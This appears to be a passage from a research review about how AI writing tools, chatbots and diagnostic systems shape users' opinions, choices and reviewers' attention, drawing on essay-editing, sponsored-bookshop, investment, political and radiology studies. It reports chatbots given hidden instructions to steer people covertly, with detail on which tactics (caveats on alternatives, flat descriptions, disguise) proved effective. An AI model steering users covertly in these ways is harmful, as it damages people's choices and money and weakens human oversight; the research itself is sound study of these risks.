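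Rejecting a suggestion may not cancel its effect, and this matters more for human review than the difference does. Suppose the caseworker has to write her own reasons for a refusal, so that she doesn't merely confirm the system's recommendation. She types "The claimant" and the software suggests "has not provided sufficient medical evidence". She deletes this, but she is now thinking about gaps in the evidence rather than what the evidence shows.

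### Edits that change what a text argues

*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when language models revise drafts by writers who have already decided what to say. It used 86 student essays about self-driving cars from 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Each student had revised the essay after an expert commented on it. The researchers gave the same drafts and comments to three language models, with instructions that ranged from making a general revision to correcting only the grammar.

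To compare meanings, the researchers converted each essay into an embedding, a set of numbers that places texts with similar content close together. The students' revisions moved their essays short distances in various directions. The models' revisions moved them further and mostly in the same direction, even when the models were told to correct only the grammar. One student had concluded that America was perhaps not ready for self-driving cars because "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons". A model's grammar edit reversed the comparison to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits".

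Abdulhai and colleagues found that including the expert's comments made the models' revisions less uniform. This is evidence against the objection that the comments invited such changes, though some of them did concern claims and evidence. A better objection is that embeddings also respond to vocabulary and style, so a large movement shows that the text changed a lot but not that its conclusion did. The evidence for changed conclusions consists mainly of examples, and the article does not establish how often a grammar edit reverses a claim.

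In an experiment in the same article, 100 people wrote about whether money leads to happiness, 55 of them with access to a chatbot. Among the 27 who had it generate much of their text, the share of neutral essays was 68.9 per cent higher than in the control group, equivalent to a rise from 30 in every hundred to about 51. But these 27 people had chosen to rely heavily on the chatbot, and people without a firm opinion may be more likely to do that. They noticed some difference in their essays, which they rated as less creative and much less in their own voice, but they were about as satisfied as the people who had written unaided.

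Professional reviewers may be affected as well. Abdulhai and colleagues compared about 9,000 pairs of reviews submitted to a 2026 machine-learning conference. Each pair covered the same paper, and a detection tool had classified one review as human-written and the other as AI-generated. The reviews classified as AI-generated gave slightly higher scores, averaging 4.43 against 4.13 (the article's abstract puts the gap at a full point, which doesn't match these averages). They also commented less on clarity and more on reproducibility and scalability. A conference that relies on such reviews is partly applying a model's criteria for a good paper, whether or not the reviewers realise it.

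### Polishing posts on contested topics

*AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues, 2026) measured whether AI edits push the opinions expressed in a text in a consistent direction. Nine language models drafted or improved short texts on 13 contested topics, with instructions to preserve the author's voice and meaning. Software then scored the original and the new version from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour).

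The models shifted posts in consistent directions, for example towards gun control and against atheism. One of them, a version of Google's Gemma, made posts more favourable to their subject on five of the six topics in one dataset. Those five included both Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump, so part of the shift may be general enthusiasm rather than a political leaning. A model's stated opinions also did not reliably predict its edits. The models' answers to direct questions about atheism were favourable, but their edits tended to shift posts against it.

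*AI-powered social media can subtly manipulate opinion at scale, new study finds* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and colleagues, 2026), the university's July announcement, describes the models as having "consistently changed the direction" of posts. This wording is easy to misread because the researchers excluded every edited post that had switched sides from the main analysis, reasoning that an author would probably not publish it. The result therefore concerns how strongly a post supports its side, though the pattern was similar when the researchers included the posts that had switched.

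Tsirtsis and colleagues then used a mathematical model to ask what such edits would do to a whole network. Each person has an initial opinion *x*(0) and a stubbornness λ. At each step, her opinion becomes

*x*(*t* + 1) = λ*x*(0) + (1 − λ) × the average of her contacts' opinions as their edited posts express them

Suppose that everyone has a stubbornness of 0.3, that the average initial opinion is 0.40, and that editing moves every post a tenth of the way towards 0.80. One round of editing shifts the average post by 0.04. But readers adjust their opinions, write their next posts from there, and have those edited too. If influence between contacts is symmetrical, the average opinion eventually shifts by

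0.04 × 0.7 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1) ≈ 0.076

That is nearly twice the effect of a single round. In simulations on a real Twitter network, with 60 per cent of users editing their posts this way, the eventual shift was up to 8.9 times the one-off bias. No people took part, so the results show what would happen if readers took edited posts at face value and updated their opinions as the model assumes.

### A changed text and a changed mind

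None of these editing results shows that a writer's opinion changed. A student whose essay now favours self-driving cars may still think they are a bad idea, and can notice the change by comparing the essay with her draft. If her opinion had also shifted, she would judge the essay by her new opinion and find that it fits. With autocomplete, there may be no earlier draft to check. Mor Naaman, one of the researchers behind the autocomplete experiments, told Science News that he asks AI for help only after writing down his own thoughts.

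Writers may approve an AI-altered version of their text even when their opinions have not changed. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) in effect tested human-in-the-loop oversight where reviewers were the best authority on the subject, their own opinions. In the main study, 1,501 British adults wrote paragraphs on political questions. They then received an AI-written version and had to edit it until it reflected their opinion. They changed it only 23 per cent of the time, usually slightly, and preferred it to their own paragraph 63 per cent of the time.

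Readers who did not know which paragraphs involved AI rated the writers of the AI versions 4.5 points more extreme and 7.8 points more confident on a 100-point scale. Most writers had said they would not want to seem more extreme, but a disclaimer about such distortions did not reliably change how often they edited. Instructing the AI model to preserve the writer's position did not significantly help either. Having software choose the version that best matched the writer's own position cut the added extremity by more than half, but writers liked the results less.

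About half of those who preferred the AI paragraph said that it reflected their opinion better than their own did. It may have expressed what they had struggled to say, or reading it may have changed what they took their opinion to be. Röttger and colleagues cannot tell which, because they did not measure whether writers' opinions had changed. In a separate experiment, AI-written paragraphs shifted readers' opinions by 1.4 points more than human-written ones did. This supports the network model's assumption that edited posts influence their readers, though the effect was modest.

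Röttger's participants had to give the model their position or their reasons, whereas the people writing about money and happiness could ask for an essay without taking a side. This difference may explain why AI made the first group seem more extreme while the second group's essays were neutral. *Voice Under Revision*, a 2026 article, reports a less political change that is hard to prevent. When AI rewrote personal stories, it removed words that link causes to effects, even when the model was told to preserve the author's voice.

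### From the laboratory to ordinary assistants

The experiments that found shifts in opinion measured them shortly after people finished writing. A shift of half a point might fade by the next day, or it might grow in someone who uses the same assistant every day. The participants were online volunteers with little at stake. Someone writing to colleagues under her own name might read suggestions more carefully, or less carefully if she is in a hurry.

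The researchers had also deliberately made their assistants strongly biased. In the 2023 experiment, 86 per cent of the full sentences the assistant suggested supported the intended side. The editing studies show that models can slant a text without being told to, but they do not show that these smaller slants change users' opinions.

Companies can also introduce a bias through the instructions they give a model. Tsirtsis and colleagues used 78 old posts about abortion to test the "Explain this post" button on X, which has the chatbot Grok add context to other people's posts. Grok's statements supported the post 35 per cent of the time when it was pro-choice and most of the time when it was pro-life. The researchers traced the difference to one line of the instructions, in which X asked for insights "challenging mainstream narratives". Without that line, the bias was no longer statistically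 significant. X had published the instructions, but a user who pressed the button would have seen only three short statements about the post.

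## Chatbots that steer users covertly

A chatbot has more ways to influence people than a writing assistant does, because people ask it what their options are, how they compare and which to choose. It can also tailor each answer to what the user has just said. Chatbots are expensive to run, and several companies have begun experimenting with advertising in them. To find out what a chatbot with a hidden aim could do, researchers have instructed chatbots to push people towards a particular book, investment or opinion.

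### A bookshop with hidden sponsors

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, recruited 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books. Each person chose one book from a catalogue of 5,495 real titles, which cost $7.40 on average, and expected to receive it. Software picked a fifth of the books at random to count as sponsored, so they were no better or worse on average than the others. The researchers compared five arrangements:

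- **Search:** A search page listed two sponsored books at the top of every ten results.
- **Chat with placement:** A chatbot recommended books with the sponsored one first, but described them all neutrally.
- **Chat with persuasion:** The chatbot also had hidden instructions to persuade the user to pick sponsored books.
- **Labelled persuasion:** The chatbot again tried to persuade, but the researchers warned participants that it would promote some books, and those books carried a "Sponsored" label.
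- **Concealed persuasion:** There was no warning or label, and the hidden instructions told the chatbot to persuade so subtly that the user would not notice any bias.

| Arrangement | Chose a sponsored book | Reported any bias | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 22.4% | 11.7% | 2.9% |
| Chat with placement | 26.8% | 10.7% | 3.6% |
| Chat with persuasion | 61.2% | 22.3% | 17.9% |
| Labelled persuasion | 55.5% | 39.9% | 35.1% |
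| Concealed persuasion | 40.7% | 14.6% | 9.5% |

People choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book 20 per cent of the time. Putting sponsored books first made little difference, whether on a search page or in a chat. Order mattered much more in the election experiments, probably because people can compare ten book titles at a glance but not thirty web pages. Instructing the chatbot to persuade users more than doubled how often they chose sponsored books. The chatbots ran on five leading models from different companies, and the researchers found no significant differences between them.

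To measure detection, the researchers asked participants afterwards whether they had noticed any bias or steering. Those who said yes identified the books they thought the system had favoured, and their score was the share of those books that were sponsored. Those who said no scored zero. The average score is therefore the share of people who reported bias multiplied by their average accuracy. For chat with persuasion, that is 22.3 per cent × 80.1 per cent ≈ 17.9 per cent. The scores are low mainly because most people reported no bias. In the concealed group, the few who reported bias were correct on 68 per cent of the books they named.

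Some people also reported bias when the chatbot had described every book neutrally. Using that group as the baseline gives a *d′* of about 0.48 for persuasion and 0.19 for concealed persuasion. The second figure is close to the 0.25 in the masked-word example, where sensitivity was almost useless. The baseline is imperfect because the neutral chatbot still listed sponsored books first.

The labelled group's answers give a reason to think that the other groups were more aware than they reported. The researchers had told the labelled group about the promotion and labelled the books, yet 60 per cent reported no bias. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people saw the labels without connecting them to the chatbot's arguments. Participants may also not have thought of a declared advertisement as bias. Either way, asking about bias failed to identify many people who had been told about the promotion,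 as it did when Epstein's participants saw a banner about biased search results.

The label's effect on choices is uncertain too. It lowered the choice of sponsored books by 5.7 percentage points, but this was not statistically significant, and the confidence interval runs from a fall of 15.2 points to a rise of 3.8. The label might therefore have removed nearly half of the effect of persuasion, or none of it. The researchers tested the labelled and concealed versions in February 2026, a few weeks after the other three, so comparisons between the two periods are not strictly randomised. They recruited people the same way both times, so a large distortion is unlikely.

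### What debriefing changed

After choosing a book, participants could keep it or take a dollar instead. Between 30 and 39 per cent kept the book, with no significant differences between the groups. The researchers then explained the experiment, revealed which books were sponsored and offered the same choice again.

The share of people who kept their book hardly changed in the search group, but it fell by 3.2 percentage points in the chat group with placement and by about 5 points in each of the three groups with persuasion. In the unlabelled persuasion group, about 152 of the 404 people had kept their book, and 26 of them gave it up after the debriefing. The fall was just as large among people who had seen the warning and labels, which suggests that they learned something from the debriefing that they had not learned from the labels.

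Salvi and colleagues conclude that the chatbots had created genuine conviction, because most people who had kept their book still kept it. But participants could exchange it only for a dollar, not for another book. The result therefore shows only that most of these people preferred their book to a dollar. They might still have chosen a different one without the chatbot's influence.

A factual correction can work better than this kind of disclosure. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had chatbots argue for or against conspiracy theories that participants were unsure about. The chatbots could move belief substantially in either direction, but later corrections reversed the effect of those that had argued for a conspiracy. In the autocomplete experiments, telling people afterwards that the assistant was biased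 did not reduce the shift in their opinions. Such a debriefing tells people only that something influenced them, without the reason to reject a particular claim that a correction gives. Corrections are not an option when a chatbot shifts someone's taste in books, because there is no false claim to correct.

### Underselling the alternatives

The chatbots praised nearly all the sponsored books and played down the others. In the unlabelled persuasion group, they attached caveats or warnings to other books 55 percentage points more often than to sponsored ones. They also gave other books flat, minimal descriptions 42 percentage points more often, and wrote an average of 67 more words about each sponsored book. They rarely made outright false claims.

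Salvi and colleagues found that the strongest predictors of someone choosing a sponsored book were caveats about other books and flat descriptions of them, followed by linking the sponsored book to the user's tastes. Praise did not predict the choice, perhaps because nearly every sponsored book received it. The chatbots chose their techniques during each conversation, so some of these correlations may reflect the kind of user who prompted a technique rather than the technique's effect.

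The same analysis suggests why concealed persuasion was weaker. Chatbots told to hide their intent described other books flatly only 8 percentage points more often, and wrote only 29 extra words about each sponsored book. Differences in technique and wording accounted for over 90 per cent of the gap between concealed and unlabelled persuasion.

Selective neglect is hard for a reader to catch because every sentence can be true. Suppose a caseworker reads a summary that spends a paragraph on a missed appointment and half a line on a consultant's letter. She can check both statements against the file and find them accurate, but the difference in length still implies that the appointment matters more.

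### Steering people towards worse options

*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a chatbot could steer people towards options that would harm them. Its 233 participants considered imaginary problems about either money or personal conflicts. Each problem had one good solution and three harmful ones, such as buying an unnecessarily expensive product or blaming oneself for a quarrel. Participants rated the solutions, discussed the problem with a chatbot and rated the solutions again.

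One chatbot was meant to help the user, a second was meant to covertly promote a harmful option, and a third had the same hidden purpose and a list of established psychological tactics. In the financial cases, people moved to a harmful option 61.4 per cent of the time with the second chatbot and 28.3 per cent with the helpful one (the article's abstract gives 62.3 and 35.8). For personal conflicts, the figures were 42.3 and 12.8 per cent.

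The psychological tactics did not make harmful choices more frequent, but they may have made people more suspicious. Among people with a financial problem, 13.2 per cent of those who used the simple manipulative chatbot mentioned hidden motives unprompted, compared with 28.9 per cent of those who used the one with tactics. These were roughly five and eleven people, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Nobody who used the helpful chatbot for a financial problem mentioned hidden motives. For personal conflicts, fewer than one in ten people voiced suspicion of any of the chatbots.

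User satisfaction is a poor test of whether a chatbot is steering people. In the financial scenarios, about 87 per cent of people called the simple manipulative chatbot helpful, compared with 97.5 per cent for the helpful one. In the personal conflict scenarios, people rated the two almost equally helpful. Similarly, Costello and colleagues found that participants rated chatbots that promoted conspiracy theories as more informative than those that debunked them.

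Sabour's participants had nothing to lose by choosing badly. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (2026), Greubel, Guhling and Herweg paid participants according to their choices in an investment task with an objectively right answer. Two providers offered funds that tracked the same index, but charged different fees. If someone invests an amount *x* in each period, pays a commission β on each purchase and gives up a share α of the final value, her return is proportional to

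(*x* − β)(1 − α)

Suppose provider A charges a commission of 1 and takes 10 per cent at the end, while B charges 5 and takes 8 per cent. Someone who invests 100 each time does better with A (99 × 0.90 = 89.1, compared with 95 × 0.92 = 87.4). Someone who invests 400 does better with B. The market affects both funds equally, so the better provider is the same however the index performs, but an investor has to calculate which it is.

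Compared with no advice, a chatbot promoting the better provider raised the share of correct choices by 23.6 percentage points, while one promoting the worse provider lowered it by 29.3 points. Human advisers with a financial incentive also steered people towards the worse provider, but less effectively. The experiment is good evidence that a chatbot can lead people into a mistake that costs them money, at least when the right answer is hard to work out.

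### Eight weeks of covert political argument

All of these experiments involved a short session on a topic the researchers had chosen. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested covert influence during ordinary use. They randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. Another used an unmodified chatbot. The third used the unmodified chatbot and then had a single conversation in which an AI openly tried to persuade them.

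Eight weeks of covert argument moved people's attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, which is so small that only a very large experiment could reliably distinguish it from zero. This was equivalent to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The one open conversation moved attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations, equivalent to 21 percentage points on the same question.

Velez and colleagues emphasise that a chatbot cannot force its users into an openly persuasive conversation. Someone who wants a recipe or help with a spreadsheet gives the chatbot no natural opening to discuss an economic policy. Suppose that one covert discussion was as persuasive as the open conversation, but only one user in eleven had one. The average effect across all users would then be 0.36 ÷ 11 ≈ 0.033, almost exactly what the researchers found. The same average could arise if everyone discussed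 the policy but the covert arguments were weak. Telling these explanations apart would require comparing users by how often the topic came up, and even then, those who raised it more often might differ in other ways.

The timing may also have favoured the open conversation, because some covert arguments could have come weeks before the final survey. According to *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), 36 to 42 per cent of a persuasive conversation's effect remained a month later. If the open conversation's effect faded at that rate, it would still be about 0.13 to 0.15 after a month, roughly four times the effect of the covert argument. So fading is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

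### Whether concealment costs strength

An operator can hide a chatbot's aim by not mentioning it, and this does not seem to reduce the chatbot's influence. Salvi's chatbots were, if anything, slightly more effective without the warning and labels. In Greubel's experiment, the chatbot was equally effective whether or not participants knew that it belonged to a bank with a financial interest in their choice.

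Disguising the argument itself seems to reduce its influence. In the bookshop experiment, unlabelled persuasion raised the choice of sponsored books 34.4 percentage points above placement alone, while concealed persuasion raised it by 13.8 points, 40 per cent as much. In the political experiment, covert argument had less than a tenth of the effect of an open conversation.

This may be because a chatbot cannot present a lot of evidence for one side without appearing to argue. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with champion debaters and professional canvassers across 18,978 conversations. The AI systems were more persuasive, apparently because they could quickly produce large amounts of information. When the researchers restricted an AI to human typing speeds and message lengths, coached human experts could match it.

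*The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) also found that chatbots moved opinions when researchers had explicitly told them to argue for one side, but that ordinary informational conversations with politically slanted models had no measurable effect. The slanted models were not trying to persuade anyone, so this result is weak evidence of what a chatbot could do if it tried to persuade users covertly.

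The figures of 40 per cent and less than a tenth measure how much influence chatbots lost through disguise in two different settings. Everyone in the bookshop had come to discuss books, so the chatbot could promote a sponsored title in any recommendation, whereas users of the political chatbot might seldom have mentioned the policy. The political chatbot also argued against a view its users already held, while few shoppers would have had firm opinions about five unfamiliar novels. Choosing the wrong novel also matters less to most people than giving up a political position. The bookshop isolates the effect of disguise better because both of its chatbots had the same opportunities to influence users.

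Even there, disguising the persuasion may have weakened it about as much as it reduced reports of bias. Compared with neutral descriptions, unlabelled persuasion shifted about 34 choices per 100 users and led to about 12 extra reports of bias, or roughly three shifted choices per report. Concealed persuasion shifted about 14 choices and led to 4 extra reports, a similar ratio, although random variation alone could account for those 4. A company that wanted only to sell sponsored books would have done better to label them openly than to disguise its persuasion. Disguise makes more sense for someone who would be ruined if users found out.

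### Laboratory results and real influence

In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that laboratory results greatly overstate AI's influence in politics. People in experiments have agreed to give a chatbot their attention, while voters can ignore it. Participants also may not hold their views strongly. One campaign in the 2026 US midterm elections reported that only 1.7 per cent of the voters it targeted with chatbots replied, and that 10 to 20 per cent of those stayed engaged for an hour or more. That is about two or three of every thousand voters targeted.

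*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) separates persuasion into two steps, receiving a message and accepting it. The average effect on a population is roughly the share of people who receive the message multiplied by its effect on them. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, reports a British experiment with more than 42,000 people in which conversations with AI moved opinions by about 10 points on a 100-point scale. If only 1.7 per cent of voters had such a conversation, the average voter would move by 0.17 points. Simon, who studies the effects of AI on society at Oxford, also considers getting people's attention harder than changing their minds. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) points out that most research on AI persuasion measures the attitudes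 of people who had no choice about seeing the message.

Tadepalli's evidence from election results is weaker. Republicans accounted for about 90 per cent of spending on AI-generated advertisements in the midterms, yet polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. But many other things affect an election, and nobody knows how Republicans would have done without the advertisements. The evidence also concerns advertisements rather than conversations.

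The field experiment by Velez and colleagues is better evidence because it randomised people who were already using a chatbot. Joshua Kalla, who worked on that experiment, had also found strong persuasion in surveys. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested seven models on 19,145 people and found that the models outperformed standard campaign advertisements. Because Kalla worked on both studies, the contrast between their results isn't just a disagreement between sceptics and enthusiasts.

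The main reply is that many real decisions resemble those in the laboratory. People often have weak or no opinions about which product to buy or how to vote on an obscure proposal. Experiments during recent elections suggest that such opinions are easier to change. In the 2024 US presidential race, a chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward her on a 100-point scale, according to *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank. Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion* reports that the largest shift came on a state ballot measure about psychedelic drugs, and that less-informed people were the easiest to persuade.

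The bookshop choice had extremely low stakes. Most participants preferred a dollar to the book they had just chosen, and in a pilot study nearly everyone preferred two dollars. The chatbots had also selected all of the books to match what the user had asked for. It is easy to sway someone between five suitable books that she values at less than two dollars each, so we should not expect a 34-point shift in the choice of a mortgage. But Greubel's participants were choosing an investment for real money, and the chatbot moved them by almost as much. The calculation was difficult, so they had reason to rely on advice even though the outcome mattered to them.

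The laboratory effects include changes in behaviour as well as in survey answers. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations to Save the Children. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports that a conversation with AI raised the share of people who signed real petitions by 19.7 percentage points. However, the AI's effects on attitudes did not predict its effects on behaviour. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), Cheung reports that participants found AI advisers more convincing than human ones, but made the same donation decisions as people who had received no advice. This may be because Cheung's advisers were helping people decide whether to donate, whereas Hackenburg's AI was trying to raise money.

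The sceptics' strongest argument is about attention, and it mostly does not apply to human review. A voter can ignore a campaign's chatbot, but a caseworker's job is to read what the system writes about each claim. The relevant topic also always comes up, because every summary is about whether to pay someone. The caseworker probably has no prior opinion about a claimant she has never met, and like Greubel's investors she may find the right answer hard to work out. In these respects she resembles the investors more than the political chatbot's users. Unlike the investors, she has training and experience of similar cases, and may have to justify her decision to a supervisor or a tribunal. These could protect her, but none of the experiments tested people deciding cases as part of their job.

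## How an AI system shapes its reviewer's attention

Studies of radiologists provide some of the best evidence on how AI influences professional reviewers. Many radiologists already use AI systems that mark suspicious areas on an X-ray. Eye trackers can record where they look, and biopsies or later scans can reveal what they missed.

An AI system can influence a reviewer before she forms an opinion of its output, by determining which cases she sees and which parts of them stand out. This often helps her, because an X-ray or a forty-page file contains more than she can study closely. But it weakens oversight when it draws her attention away from the system's mistakes.

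### Which cases reach the reviewer

Some AI systems determine how much human attention each case gets. In MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening with 105,934 women, an AI system scored the X-rays of about half the women from 1 to 10 for risk. AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows* reports that one radiologist read the X-rays scored 1 to 9, while two read those scored 10. Two radiologists read every X-ray from the other women, as is standard.

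The researchers counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds, sometimes because the last screening missed them. HealthDay's *AI supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (2026) reports 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. This result met the trial's standard for showing that screening with AI was no worse than standard screening. It is strong evidence that a good system can direct human attention sensibly.

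But a reviewer cannot correct errors in cases that never reach her. Suppose the caseworker's office handles 1,000 claims and the system gets 50 of them wrong. It decides most claims alone and sends her the 100 it is least certain about, which include 20 of the errors. Even if she never makes a mistake, she can correct only 40 per cent of the system's errors, and she cannot learn about the other 30 from her own work.

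AI sorting may also affect how a radiologist judges the cases she does see. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* warns that a list AI has filled with high-risk cases may subconsciously change how much evidence she wants before calling something suspicious.

### What marks do to a radiologist's search

A computer's mark on an X-ray can make a radiologist look at the marked area first and at other areas less. It can also change her decision about a lump she has already found. *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection* reports an experiment in which people were more likely to mistake a cancer for a harmless lump when the computer had marked the wrong place.

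In 2012 Trafton Drew, Corbin Cunningham and Jeremy Wolfe studied the search stage with 47 untrained people, who looked for a target hidden in visual noise. For some of them, software marked 75 per cent of the targets and 10 per cent of the distractors. When the marks showed where a target might be, people performed better overall, but they missed unmarked targets more often than people who had no marks. They also looked at less of the image.

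Radiologists using a real AI system show a similar narrowing. *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (Gommers, Verboom and colleagues, 2025) reports an eye-tracking study of 12 radiologists who read 150 women's breast X-rays with and without AI. With AI, they looked directly at 9.5 per cent of the breast, down from 11.1 per cent, and spent 5.4 seconds looking at lesions, up from 4.4. They also read more accurately. The chance that a radiologist rated a randomly chosen woman with cancer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen woman without it rose from 0.93 to 0.97. Gommers and colleagues reasonably call this a more efficient search.

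AI marks can also widen a reviewer's search. *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display* (Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot study in which three radiologists read chest X-rays with boxes that the researchers had drawn but presented as AI output. When a box correctly marked a lesion, the radiologists found it faster, but then spent longer on the X-ray and covered more of the lungs. All three detected more of the correctly marked lesions than they had without boxes.

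On 12 X-rays where the lesion had no box, however, one of the three radiologists had an accuracy of 16.7 per cent, compared with 66.7 per cent in the session without boxes. The other two did slightly better in the session with boxes. When readers differ this much, averaging their results would hide one who had stopped checking, although 12 X-rays are too few to support a firm conclusion.

### When the AI system misses a cancer

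In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) chose cases that an AI system had got wrong. Ten British breast-screening readers, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 cases without AI and read them again six weeks later with it. The set included 14 cancers that the AI had missed. The readers' median sensitivity for those cancers (the share they detected) fell from 71 per cent without AI to 39 per cent with it.

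They also fixated less often on these cases, 0.44 times per second compared with 0.47. Filippo Pesapane, a breast radiologist in Milan, writes in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* (2026) that the eye-tracking data explain the loss, and he describes readers whose search had narrowed. But a 6 per cent drop in fixations seems too small to explain losing nearly half of the cancers they had detected, unless the readers skipped exactly the places where the cancers were. They may have looked at some cancers and dismissed them because the AI had not marked them.

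The results on false alarms fit this explanation. The readers correctly cleared 39 per cent of the healthy cases that the AI had wrongly marked, up from 21 per cent without AI. Each mark came with a score, and a low score may have reassured readers, which could explain why the marks did not make them more suspicious of these cases. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows a healthy breast X-ray with AI marks that scored 35 and 10 out of 100. Six of the ten readers flagged something on it without AI, but only two did with AI.

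Part of the change in gaze could be due to familiarity. Taib's readers worked without AI first and with it second, while Matsumoto's had the boxes first. In both studies the readers searched less in the second session, whether or not it had the AI. However, Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, quotes Taib's team as saying gaze changed only on cases where the AI was wrong, which familiarity would not explain. Seeing a cancer a second time also seems unlikely to make experienced readers so much worse at spotting it.

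The test exaggerates how often such misses would happen. The AI missed 14 of the test's 40 cancers because the researchers had deliberately added difficult cases. The 39 per cent figure estimates only how well readers catch the AI's misses.

Radiologists are unlikely to notice a change in their own search. Pesapane calls automation bias "invisible from the inside". *Systematic viewing in radiology* cites several studies in which most radiologists and students said they examined images in a fixed order, but recordings of their eye movements showed no such order. Drew and Williams (2017), in *Simple eye-movement feedback during visual search is not helpful*, note that readers never looked directly at about a third of the lung nodules they missed in screening. People who declare an image clear evidently do not know which parts they skipped.

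### Wrong suggestions and experience

Experience helps, but how much depends on the mistake. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, had 27 radiologists grade 50 breast X-rays on the standard scale of suspicion, with a suggested grade from what they believed was an AI system. The suggestions were always right for the first ten X-rays and wrong for 12 of the remaining 40. These are the shares of X-rays that the radiologists graded correctly:

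| Radiologists' experience | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced group got more than half of the grades wrong when the suggestion was wrong. But nobody graded the X-rays without a suggestion, so the gap between the columns combines the help from right suggestions with the harm from wrong ones. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, also cautions against applying the figures to practice, because the AI was simulated. A system that was wrong on 30 per cent of cases would probably soon lose its users' trust.

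Very experienced readers seem to be least misled by an AI system's false alarms. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined brain scans on which an AI system had sometimes marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm (a bulge in an artery). Inexperienced readers called 63 per cent of the harmless features unremarkable without the AI's marks, but only 23 per cent with them. Very experienced readers called 63 per cent unremarkable both times.

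This may be because an expert can inspect and reject a wrong mark but has nothing to disagree with when a mark is missing. Taib's readers were experienced too, and they still overlooked cancers they had detected six weeks earlier. Similarly, the caseworker can open the file and refute a false statement in a summary, but nothing in the summary prompts her to look for a letter it leaves out.

An AI system can also change what a reviewer does without changing what she concludes. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* describes trainee radiologists who saw wrong estimates of cancer risk. In 19.4 per cent of the cases they classified correctly, they still changed the patient's treatment plan to fit the estimate. A supervisor who audited only their classifications would have missed these changes.

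An AI can still mislead reviewers when they are shown what it based its answer on. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports a study by Pesapane and colleagues in which heatmaps showed the areas that most affected the AI's answer. About one in five deliberately falsified answers still biased the radiologist's decision.

### Better decisions and a weaker check

AI support can improve radiologists' overall results even though it makes them worse at catching the AI's mistakes. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes PRAIM, a German study of 463,094 women. Radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.7 without it, and they did not call back more women for further tests when they used it. The radiologists chose when to use the AI, so the two groups of women may have differed, but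 the randomised Swedish trial also found better results with AI support.

An example with invented numbers shows how both can be true. Suppose that an AI system marks 90 out of 100 cancers and misses 10. Without it, a radiologist finds 80 per cent of the first kind and 70 per cent of the second. With it, she finds 90 per cent of the marked cancers but only 40 per cent of the unmarked ones:

- **Without AI:** 72 + 7 = 79 cancers found.
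- **With AI:** 81 + 4 = 85 cancers found.

Her patients are better off on average, and a hospital would be right to keep the system. But she is now a weaker safeguard against the AI's misses, because she finds four of those ten cancers instead of seven. A trial that counts only the total would not reveal this drop. If a software update made the AI miss 30 cancers instead of 10, she would find 75 (63 + 12), fewer than she would have found alone.

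### What the reviewer reads first

When a system summarises material, the order of reading matters as well as the content. Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *First Impressions*, tested this with 278 Americans and four products from Amazon, which displays AI summaries of customer reviews:

1. Participants read the seller's description of a product, imagining that they were buying it for a friend, and rated it on a five-point scale.
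2. Half then read an AI summary, while the others read four customer reviews. They rated the product again.
3. Each group read whatever it had not yet seen and gave a final rating.

The researchers had edited real summaries into favourable and unfavourable versions, and chose reviews that were all favourable or all unfavourable. The AI summary shifted ratings in its own direction by about 0.9 points when people read it before the reviews, but by about 0.4 when they read it after. The customer reviews had about the same influence whether people read them first or second. When the summary and the reviews conflicted, people tended to side with the reviews.

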